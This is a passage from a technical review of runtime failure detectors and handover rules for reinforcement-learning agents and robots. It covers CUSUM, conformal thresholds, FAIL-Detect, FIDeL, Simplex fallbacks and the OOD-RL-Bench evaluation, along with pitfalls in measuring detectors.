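Apart from the scale, adding up these logarithms is the same as running a CUSUM with a slack of δ/2. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios attains the theoretical lower limit on delay for a given rate of false alarms, and that other scores take longer. But computing these ratios requires knowing how the scores are distributed during a problem, which developers rarely know for problems they have not seen.

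*CUSP* (2026) applies a CUSUM to off-road vehicle navigation. Since normal scores differ between sites, it uses a short warm-up drive at each site to rescale the scores and set the alarm threshold. It rescales with the median and the median absolute deviation, which a few unusual frames hardly affect.

Some robot monitors use a running total without slack or resets. Agia used such totals for nearly all the detectors he compared. Suppose a normal run lasts 100 steps with a score of 1 per step, and the threshold is 110. If a problem triples the score starting at step 60, the alarm comes 17 steps later, but if the problem starts at step 10, the alarm comes 34 steps later. A slow but harmless run of 120 steps also sets off the alarm.

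### A test for falling rewards

If rewards are available during deployment, a rule can check them directly. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) compares an agent's recent rewards with those in recorded reference episodes. Testing only the average reward wastes information because rewards vary far more at some steps than at others. Rewards can also be correlated over long periods, as in a simulation of a running cheetah where the correlations lasted for hundreds of steps.

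Their test uses a weighted sum of the rewards X and raises an alarm if the sum is too low:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards at different steps of an episode, and 1 is a column of ones. If the steps are independent, each reward's weight is one divided by its variance. For example, if the rewards at two independent steps have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a fault that lowers both rewards by 1 lowers their plain sum by 2, which is about 0.2 of the sum's standard deviation. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the same fault lowers the weighted sum by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation of the weighted sum.

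Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more powerful than this one. Without the normality assumption, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain average when it includes enough past episodes.

The threshold needs care because the monitor tests repeatedly on overlapping, correlated data. Greenberg and Mannor set it by simulation:

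1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into a sequence as long as the monitoring period.
2. Run every test that the monitor would run on this sequence. Record the smallest p-value, which is the probability of rewards at least this low if nothing has changed.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose a threshold that 5% of the recorded minima fall below.

Keeping the episodes whole preserves the correlations within them, and the simulated tests overlap exactly as the real ones will. In the cheetah task, a monitoring period of 50 episodes includes 4,000 tests, yet only about 5% of the periods without a fault gave a false alarm. The procedure worked similarly well for a pendulum and a walking humanoid. Each false-alarm rate comes from 100 periods, so an error of two or three percentage points would be hard to notice.

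The weighted tests always detected an increase in the penalty for large actions, usually within a few episodes. The average reward, an ordinary CUSUM and a standard multivariate test mostly missed it. On the pendulum, the average reward failed to detect the change even when the penalty tripled.

The weights can also give misleading results. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, the tests raised an alarm even though the total reward had increased, because rewards fell at a few heavily weighted steps. With a longer pole, the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell, and the weighted sum performed badly. Running several tests in parallel, including the plain average, gave reasonable results in every scenario.

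In a plain-language summary, Greenberg notes that the threshold procedure assumes independent episodes. A delivery robot's runs on the same rainy day are not independent, so false alarms may be more common than the simulation suggests. The method also needs more reference data than many developers have. The experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results for the cheetah. The method is better suited to detecting that an agent has got worse over several runs than to deciding whether to trust its next move. Developers can, however, apply it to any signal recorded over episodes, including the scores from earlier sections.

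### Thresholds from the maximum of each run

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms with only a few dozen normal runs. Developers run the finished agent n times, keep the highest score M_i from each successful run, and sort these maxima. The alarm sounds in a new run if any score exceeds the k-th smallest maximum.

If the new run is also normal and comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 maxima. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration maximum only if it is among the top n + 1 − k, so

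P(false alarm in the run) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

To keep this at or below a target α, the developers choose

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

| Calibration runs | Target | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 29.45 | The largest maximum |
| 99 | 5% | 95 | The 95th smallest maximum |
| 30 | 1% | 30.69 | No finite threshold |

In the last case, k would be 31 but there are only 30 maxima. Even the largest one allows a false-alarm rate of 1/31, or 3.2%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

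Using one number per run avoids the problem of correlated steps, because the comparison is between whole runs and requires no assumptions about what happens inside them. This also works for cumulative sums. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) records the highest CUSUM value in each of 50 runs and, for a 10% target, sets the threshold at the 46th smallest of these values.

The bound limits false alarms on normal runs, not missed failures. Even a detector that outputs random numbers can satisfy it, though it would flag failing runs only about as often as normal ones. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration runs and a 5% target, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

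Normal runs in deployment may also differ from those used for calibration. They might be longer, for instance, which gives the score more chances to reach a high value. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps updating a robot monitor's threshold after deployment to cope with such changes. In simulation, this kept false alarms at 8–9% of successful runs, but they rose to 19–37% when several changes occurred at once. Including failed runs in the updates can make the monitor miss more failures, because their high scores raise the threshold. In one set of tasks, the monitor flagged 94.1% of failing runs when it updated only on successes, but 29.4% when it updated after every run. Updating only on successes requires a person or another system to judge each run's outcome.

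### FAIL-Detect

The normal level of a score can change during a run. Suppose a robot arm's score is about 2 while it moves and 10 while it grips an object. A constant threshold has to be above 10, so it misses a score of 8 during the move, even though that is four times the normal value for moving.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that changes over time. (This is a different group from the one behind DreamTest.) Their system, FAIL-Detect, monitors robot policies that learned from human demonstrations, and needs only successful runs. They tried nine scores, six of which involve training a network. The best was logpZO, which trains a network on successful demonstrations to turn observations O into random noise:

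Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖²

Normal observations should turn into values typical of bell-shaped noise. An unusually large result suggests an unfamiliar observation.

To set the threshold, FAIL-Detect splits the successful calibration runs into two groups. From one group it computes the mean score μ_t at each step and a scale s_t for the normal variation there. For each run in the other group, it finds the largest deviation above the mean:

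D_j = max over t of (score_t − μ_t) / s_t

(The paper's appendix reverses the subtraction, presumably by mistake, since the rule is meant to catch high scores.) The threshold is μ_t + h × s_t, where h is the value that 95% of these deviations stay below. The conformal argument is the same as before, but uses each run's largest deviation instead of its largest score.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks: fitting a square nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can, and assembling a frame to hang a tool on. In half the simulated settings, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres during the run. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. To make these tasks harder, they pulled the towel during folding, crumpled it beforehand and placed a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained only with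 white and grey ones.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best score in each setting, so they are somewhat optimistic for anyone who has to choose a score in advance. The main simulations included 16 comparisons, covering eight settings and two measures of accuracy. The logpZO score was in the top three in 11 comparisons and came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both figures). Random network distillation was in the top three in ten. STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree, was in the top three in nine and came first in four.

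The learned scores are also faster. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to sample 256 plans.

To test the changing threshold by itself, Xu and colleagues applied it to STAC, which normally uses a constant threshold. They report weighted accuracy, which is the share of failures caught times the policy's success rate, plus the share of successes that raise no alarm times its failure rate. If the policy succeeds 98% of the time, the share of failures caught gets 98% of the weight, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.98.

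| Task | Constant threshold | Changing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Square nut, camera moved | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Hammer | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Hammer, camera moved | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Tool frame | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Tool frame, camera moved | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Can | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Can, camera moved | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The changing threshold improved accuracy in five of the eight settings, but the improvement was large only for the square nut. With the can and a moved camera, it scored 0.05, so it caught at most 6% of failures. But it raised the alarm earlier in every setting, which matters because STAC's usual alarms came after a successful run would have finished.

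*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. Its detector scores how well the latest image fits the preceding images and commands. The detector was calibrated on 19 successful runs per task with a 5% target, which made the constant threshold the highest score reached in any of those runs. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the constant threshold detected 306 of 320 failed runs and gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones. A changing threshold detected only 280 failures, with no false alarms. The normal level of this score may change less during a run because the score already takes the recent images and commands into account. A changing threshold is worth trying, but it is not always an improvement.

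FAIL-Detect's results on the real robot also show how much a detector depends on its calibration runs. When thresholds were set from runs in ordinary conditions, most detectors did worse in the changed conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but developers can't collect such runs for a change they haven't anticipated. Xu and colleagues observe that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps these should count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot working near people, but it redefines failure after the detector has raised the alarm.

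Some of these calibration sets were also too small for a 5% guarantee, which requires at least 19 runs. In five of the eight real-robot configurations, Xu and colleagues set h using only 12 to 18 runs. With 12 runs, the lowest rate they could guarantee is 7.7%.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

A threshold that depends on elapsed time relies on each run keeping to the same schedule. If the robot arm starts gripping five steps late, its normal gripping score of 10 comes after the threshold has dropped to the level for the next movement.

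FIDeL, from Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, compares images by content instead of by time. It works in three stages:

1. A pretrained vision network divides each demonstration image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. FIDeL stores their means and standard deviations for every step. At run time, it finds the stored step whose patches match the current image at the lowest total cost, and that cost is the anomaly score.
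2. Each patch has its own conformal threshold for the matching step. FIDeL flags the image if more than a chosen percentage of patches exceed their thresholds.
3. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives a description of the task, the matching demonstration image, the current image and a map of the suspicious patches. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

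The last stage handles changes in the image that don't affect the task, such as a person walking past in the background. It runs only on flagged images, so it cannot catch a failure that looks normal.

Rolland and colleagues recorded a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, with a person operating the robot. Each task included several types of anomaly, some harmless and some not. They also tested a learned policy on soldering. Before any threshold was applied, FIDeL's anomaly score had an AUROC of 0.705 on the ten tasks and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO.

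When only real failures counted as correct detections, the share of non-failure soldering images that the system left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. The vision-language model reversed much of this drop but made the system miss some failures. With all three stages, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of the others unflagged.

A false-alarm rate of 25% per image is high for a monitor that checks many images in a run. If one flagged image were enough to stop the robot, few runs would finish, so FIDeL would probably also need a cumulative rule. Its conformal guarantee comes from human demonstrations, and a learned policy's successful runs may look different. In their own system, Huang and colleagues found that the policy's successful runs had slightly lower maximum scores than demonstrations, so thresholds set from demonstrations would raise alarms less readily. Other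 policies may move less smoothly than the people they learned from, which could cause more false alarms.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that FIDeL can miss errors that depend on order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence. Each image matches some moment in a demonstration, and the score does not account for the order of those moments.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A 5% limit on false alarms doesn't determine whether a handover is worthwhile. That also depends on the chance of a bad action and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the next action is bad, C the cost of a needless handover, and L the loss that a needed handover avoids. Trusting the agent has an expected loss of pL, and handing over has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Handing over is better when

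pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L)

On the delivery robot's icy corner, the returns were 14.3 for success, −10 for getting stuck and −5.95 for a handover to a person who takes twenty steps. A needless handover lowers the return by C = 14.3 + 5.95 = 20.25, and a needed one raises it by only L = 10 − 5.95 = 4.05, so the threshold is 20.25 / 24.3, or 83%. If the person needs only eight steps, C falls to 9.95 and L rises to 14.35, which lowers the threshold to 41%. The robot has a 50% chance of getting stuck, so under this rule it hands over only to the faster person, as it does under the handover definition.

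The rule requires a probability, but most of the scores so far are distances, errors or amounts of disagreement. Developers can convert a score into a probability by counting how often actions with similar scores turned out badly, if they have enough labelled examples from similar conditions. The probability also depends on how common bad actions are overall. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of bad actions and gives false alarms on 5% of good ones. If 1% of actions are bad, an action that triggers the alarm has an 11% chance of being bad. If 10% are bad, the chance is 57%. With a threshold of 41%, the alarm justifies a handover only in the second case.

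When C and L are uncertain, a rough estimate of their ratio is still useful. If a missed problem is about fifty times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 2%, and if it is thirty times as bad, the threshold is about 3%. Both are far below the 50% threshold of a rule that stops the agent only when a problem is more likely than not.

### Handing control back and failing to recover

After a handover, the system needs a rule for returning control. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, a score hovering near it can make control switch back and forth at every step. Engineers have studied this problem in the Simplex architecture, a 1994 design in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler, safer one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the traditional form of the design, the safe controller stays in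 charge permanently after a switch.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, use two thresholds to switch between a neural network that balances a pendulum and a safe controller. They compute an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its supporting arm. The index is 0 at perfect balance, and below 1 the safe controller should be able to recover. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead keeps the safe controller in charge for a minimum time so that the system can settle.

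A low reliability score is weak evidence that the agent is safe to use again. If the robot stops on ice, its wheels no longer slip, so the prediction error falls to normal. A rule based only on this score would return control to the agent, and the robot would slip again. The system might instead have the robot make a short, slow test movement, or wait until the robot has left the area. Disagreement within an ensemble is easier to monitor, because the policies can keep proposing actions that the robot does not carry out.

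The fallback, or safe controller, also has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Since the state can change between checks, the monitor has to switch before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the monitor switches when the system could leave the safe region within two checking intervals. Checking more often gives the high-performance controller more freedom but can cause more switching.

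Suppose the delivery robot is travelling towards the kerb at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.25 metres to stop. With ten checks a second, it covers another 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at least 0.35 metres from the kerb. If the alarm comes from a CUSUM that needs ten checks, the robot travels a full metre before the alarm sounds, and it can stop in time only if the problem starts at least 1.25 metres from the kerb. On ice, where it might brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, the 1.25 metres becomes 2 metres.

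The conditions that make the agent unreliable can also weaken the fallback. For example, a recovery region calculated for dry ground would be too large on ice. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute the region for current conditions during operation and choose among several fallback controllers. A more accurate estimate can also give the learned controller more freedom, because a region that is too small makes the controller hand over control when recovery would still be easy.

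If a monitor checks only the current state, one bad action can carry the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteeing against this would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was tightly limited and their estimated region was much smaller than the true one. The problem never arose in their experiments, but it might with a faster system or a less cautious estimate.

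If the robot is already sliding and neither controller can stop it, a handover avoids no loss, so L is 0 and the cost rule gives a threshold of 100%, however bad the next action is. An alarm could still warn people nearby, but a handover would have helped only while the robot could still brake.

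## Judging whether a reliability signal is good

Developers have to test a reliability signal in several ways, because it can do well on one test and fail another. For example, an alarm that sounds early on icy days is not much use to the delivery robot if it also sounds on most dry days.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| The signal ranks harmful steps above harmless ones | AUROC, with labels based on harm |
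| It warns early enough to act | Share of preventable failures where the alarm came while the fallback could still help |
| It keeps its false-alarm rate | Share of new normal runs with an alarm, compared with the target |
| It ignores harmless novelty | Share of runs with an alarm among changed runs that the agent handles well |
| It does not merely rise with time | AUROC against normal runs at the same time step |
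| It is cheap to run | The slowest decision on the real hardware, compared with the time between actions |

The false-alarm rate needs its own test because calibration can go wrong unnoticed. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, the DEXTER detector adds its scores into a cumulative sum and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold, which is meant to happen in 1% of normal runs. As printed, the calibration procedure lets the sum fall below zero, but the deployed rule resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. Suppose a normal run begins with low scores that take the sum to −20, and later scores then add 15. The calibration records a maximum of 0, while the deployed sum reaches 15. The threshold may therefore be too low and the true false-alarm rate above 1%, though the released code may not have this mismatch. Testing on new normal runs would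 reveal such a problem, but only with many runs. For example, with a 5% target and 100 runs, the expected number of false alarms is 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so 8 alarms would not prove that anything is wrong.

### Requirements for uncertainty estimates

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, propose four requirements for agents that estimate their own uncertainty:

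- Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
- During training, an agent that explores according to its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that explores according to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance.
- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments that are very different from the training environment.
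- After training, an agent that takes epistemic uncertainty into account when choosing actions should cope better with new environments than one that uses aleatoric uncertainty.

Only two of the requirements apply to a warning signal: uncertainty should fall during training, and it should be higher in different environments. The other two are about how the agent chooses its actions. Falling uncertainty is a useful early check. If an agent's uncertainty about a task doesn't fall while it practises that task, the estimate is probably measuring something other than a lack of data. Charpentier and colleagues tested four methods on three small control tasks, and only PostNet passed this check. PostNet is a network that also estimates how common similar inputs were in training.

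The requirement about different environments seems to conflict with ignoring harmless novelty. Charpentier and colleagues recognise this and argue that an agent should be more uncertain in environments where it does not generalise. They therefore track reward and uncertainty together as a disturbance grows stronger. When they disturbed the observations, rewards fell and uncertainty rose for PostNet and deep kernel learning, as it should. Disturbing the actions also lowered rewards, but these disturbances were the hardest to detect. When they disturbed the physics, all the agents could still earn high rewards if they took epistemic uncertainty into account, so a good uncertainty signal should have stayed low. The four requirements don't cover when a signal raises an alarm, how often it raises false alarms or how much computation it needs.

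Which method looks best also depends on the test. Ensembles did poorly when Charpentier and colleagues replaced the observations with random noise. But *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) concluded that ensembles worked best. On a pole-balancing task, its ensemble achieved an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length and 0.833 when gravity was ten times normal. On a pendulum task, the ensemble's best result was only 0.619, below the 0.727 for dropout. These are each method's best results from a large set of altered environments, including 90 versions of the pole-balancing task, so they are a poor guide to typical performance.

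Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the trained agent in every altered environment, then tested the detectors only in those where it failed. Many later studies don't do this. It ensures that the detectors are tested on changes that harm the agent's performance, but it leaves out the environments where the agent coped, which would be a good test of whether a detector avoids false alarms.

### How OOD-RL-Bench works

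In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues used OOD-RL-Bench to compare eight detectors on the same agent and faults. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander. At each step it receives eight readings (position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground) and fires one of three engines or none. Its average return was about 230, which counts as solving the game.

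The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Runs last up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166, which leaves up to 334 steps to detect it.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all readings | Time-window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly drop to zero | Time-window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
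| Some readings come in shuffled order | Time-window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and vary more | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Readings are several steps old | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| The engines repeat an old command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Every movement is larger than normal | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
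| Movements gradually become larger | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

The first five faults altered recordings of normal runs, and the other four affected the agent during live runs. The dynamics-model detector is PEDM.

Averaged over the nine faults, the detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
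| Time-window features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly a run moves away from the most similar normal run.

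These averages depend on which faults are included. Time-window features are nearly perfect on the first three faults, and without those three their average AUROC would fall from 0.839 to about 0.76.

### Comparing scores at the same time step

Suppose a detector's score is just the number of steps since the start of the run. If the fault begins at step 166, every later step has a higher score than every earlier one. Comparing the steps before and after the fault then gives a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the score does not depend on the fault.

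A null baseline can reveal whether a detector is tracking elapsed time instead of faults. The tester takes a normal run, labels the steps from 166 onward as if a fault had begun there, and calculates the AUROC. A detector that responds only to faults should score about 0.5, but one that just outputs the step number scores 1.

Lyapunov divergence had a null AUROC of 0.812, and five other detectors, including PEDM, were between 0.64 and 0.68. These scores presumably reflect how a normal landing changes over time, as the craft descends and then comes to rest. The density estimate had a null AUROC of 0.376, so its score tended to fall during normal runs. Comparing early steps with late ones makes such a detector look worse than it is.

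The same-time comparison avoids the problem. For each faulty run, Mittag and colleagues also make a normal run from the same random seed. They compare the score at step 300 of the faulty run with the normal run's scores over the same period after step 166, rather than with earlier steps of the faulty run. Because the two sets of scores cover the same steps, the step counter falls to 0.5. Lyapunov divergence falls from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while PEDM falls only from 0.935 to 0.874.

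Mittag and colleagues also calculate a corrected AUROC by subtracting the null value and adding 0.5, but they use it only as a diagnostic. It would be a poor replacement for the same-time comparison because a detector with a null AUROC of 0.68 could score at most 0.82 after the correction, even if it separated faulty and normal runs perfectly.

Comparing normal and faulty runs at the same time step has a weakness when the agent flies with the fault, because the two runs may be in different phases. If the normal craft has landed by step 300 and the faulty one is still descending, a detector can distinguish them just because one is in the air. That counts as a success even if landing late does no harm. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences deliberately, because a detector can observe how a fault affects the rest of the run.

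### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM ranked steps best, but it took an average of 271.9 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, compared with 49.2 for time-window features. PEDM was slower partly because its threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal transition, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores. PEDM's scores during a fault were usually higher than normal but often stayed below that threshold.

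A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so the average delay mixes late alarms with missed faults. PEDM's average of 334.0 for the main-engine fault means it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

False alarms also shorten the measured delay, because any alarm after step 166 counts as a detection. A detector that outputs random numbers, with its threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores, would raise an alarm after about 96 steps on average. That would put it second in the table, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance. False alarms may explain some of the fast results in OOD-RL-Bench. Time-window features took 72.6 steps to raise an alarm on delayed readings, although their AUROC for that fault was only 0.533. The cumulative sum was the fastest detector on the main-engine fault, at 145.9 steps, although its AUROC was 0.470.

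Developers can make detection delays comparable by giving every detector the same false-alarm rate, much as Rotman and colleagues calibrated their three signals to equal performance. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection* gave DEXTER and PEDM the same kind of cumulative rule and the same 1% false-alarm target. The detector with the higher AUROC was not always faster to raise an alarm. When a severe constant error affected the commands to a simulated arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but took 192 steps to raise an alarm, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.66 and took 66.

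### What the labels leave out

OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after the start of a fault as positive, whether or not the agent copes. For the five faults that alter recordings, the positive steps contain the same actions as the normal run. An AUROC of 0.999 on these faults is therefore good evidence that a detector can detect corrupted data, but not that it can detect bad decisions.

The labels may also make the main-engine fault look harder than it is. When another engine fires, or none does, that step's movement is normal, but its label is still positive. Let q be the share of steps on which the main engine fires. If a detector gives every altered step a high score and can't distinguish the rest from normal steps, its AUROC is

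q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q/2

If the main engine fires on a quarter of the steps, this comes to 0.625, close to the best result of 0.636. A detector can exceed that only by recognising after-effects of the fault, such as an unusual position. So the low score doesn't necessarily mean that PEDM missed the altered movements.

The benchmark also grades severity by the size of the physical change, not by how much return the agent loses. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each movement was 1.15 times its normal size and 0.927 when it was 2.2 times normal. The lower figure is a failure only if movements 15% larger than normal harm the landing.

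*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection* comes closer by grading its noise levels by how much reward is lost, at about 1%, 25% and 50%. However, these losses are for agents trained with the noise, and the grading doesn't measure how much reward they lose when the noise's correlation later changes.

### How many alarms are correct

PEDM's average false-positive rate of 37.8% assumes a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after a fault. Suppose that 2% of a delivery robot's steps are bad and a detector has the same two rates. In 10,000 steps, the detector flags 190 of the 200 bad ones and 3,704 of the 9,800 good ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

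190 / (190 + 3,704) = 4.9%

The signal would raise an alarm on 39% of the robot's steps, and about 95% of those alarms would be wrong. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.9%.

OOD-RL-Bench has equal numbers of positive and negative steps, so its results don't show this problem. With those proportions, 72% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

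PEDM's false-positive rate also varied widely between faults, from 0.8% on the easiest to 87.6% on the hardest, which the average does not show. If 2% of steps were bad, about 71% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate and 2.2% at the higher one, barely above the 2% expected from choosing steps at random.

Developers can't set this threshold in advance for an unknown fault, because finding it requires scores from the faulty runs. The false-alarm rate at this threshold is useful for comparing detectors, but the rate in service will depend on a threshold set from normal runs. Bad steps tend to come in groups, and a person supervising the robot will care more about how many separate interruptions are justified than about individual steps, so testers should also count alarms by incident.

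### Counting preventable accidents

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues evaluated the same alarms in two ways and got very different results. Their agent controls a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. The researchers then made the box larger, heavier or round, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it slide across the table. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

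In the first labelling, every step with a changed box counted as positive. With these labels, three detectors had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90: one that measured the distance to the nearest training state, one that predicted several steps ahead, and PEDM.

They then found the last step at which an alarm could have helped by recreating each dangerous run and freezing the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until freezing prevented the accident. An alarm was correct only if it came by that step, and any alarm in a run without an accident was false. With thresholds at the 99th percentile of normal scores, the detectors caught an average of only 52–65% of accidents in time and raised false alarms in 81–85% of the changed but harmless runs.

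The results for PEDM show how little the first measure predicts the second:

| Change | AUROC for detecting the change | Accidents in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing | Accidents detected in time | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
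| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

With the moving box, the main problem was the fallback, freezing the arm, which could prevent only 27 of 68 accidents. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored at most 40%. The published percentages are consistent with a count that includes the unpreventable accidents. If so, PEDM's 29% is 20 accidents, or about three quarters of the preventable ones. Across all five changes, PEDM gave warning in time for about 122 of 151 preventable accidents, or 81%. The detectors therefore gave better warning than the published percentages suggest, but this doesn't improve the false-alarm results.

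The heavy box is a good test of harmless novelty. The agent still delivered it in 82 of 100 runs, yet PEDM flagged more than half of the accident-free runs. Using task success as the only label would miss some accidents, because 30 runs had one, including at least 12 of the successful runs.

Freezing had to begin, on average, 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. A detector that recognises a heavy box only once the arm has lifted it may be too late. Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is very sensitive but not specific, because it doesn't determine whether an unfamiliar situation is dangerous.

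### Measuring the return protected

Counting accidents leaves out much of the cost of needless handovers. Return includes it, as quality of experience did in the streaming study.

For runs with a fault, let J_agent be the average return of the agent alone and J_rule the average return with the rule and its fallback. J_best is the return if control switches to the fallback at the best possible time, or not at all. Testers can find this time in a simulator by replaying the run with a switch at each step, as Haider and colleagues did for accidents. The share of the avoidable loss that the rule prevents is

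protected share = (J_rule − J_agent) / (J_best − J_agent)

Suppose the delivery robot averages −5 on icy days, 2 with the rule, and 5 with perfectly timed handovers. The rule protects 7 of the 10 avoidable points, or 70%. If it also reduces the return on dry days from 12 to 11.5, it is worthwhile when icy days make up a share w such that

7w > 0.5(1 − w), or w > 6.7%

If J_best and J_agent are nearly equal, either the agent is coping or the fallback can't help. The ratio then becomes unstable, and testers should report the difference between J_rule and J_agent instead. A single replay may also succeed by luck, so testers should average several replays for each switching time before choosing the best one.

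Rare disasters can still go unnoticed in an average return, as with the agent ensemble in the streaming study, so testers should also report the worst runs. Return alone also isn't enough to tell why a rule failed. A low protected share could come from a poor ranking, a threshold that is too high or a weak fallback. Step labels and alarm times help distinguish these causes.

### A test protocol with held-out faults

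Developers who tune a detector on noisy readings and test it on slightly different noise learn little about how it will respond to a stuck engine, so they should hold out entire types of fault for testing. The following protocol assumes a simulator that can save and restore its state.

1. Fix the agent and the fallback. Divide the normal runs into separate sets for fitting the detector, setting the threshold and the final test.
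2. Group the faults by type and set some groups aside. Mittag and colleagues place constant, gradual and main-engine-only changes in movement in the same family, so all three belong on the same side of the split. Developers might tune on noise and missing readings, for example, and hold out delays, stuck engines and altered physics.
3. Start each fault at a random time during a live run. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts its faults anywhere from shortly after the beginning to shortly before the end, which makes it harder for a score that rises with time to look useful. Include severities that cost the agent nothing, some of its return and most of its return.
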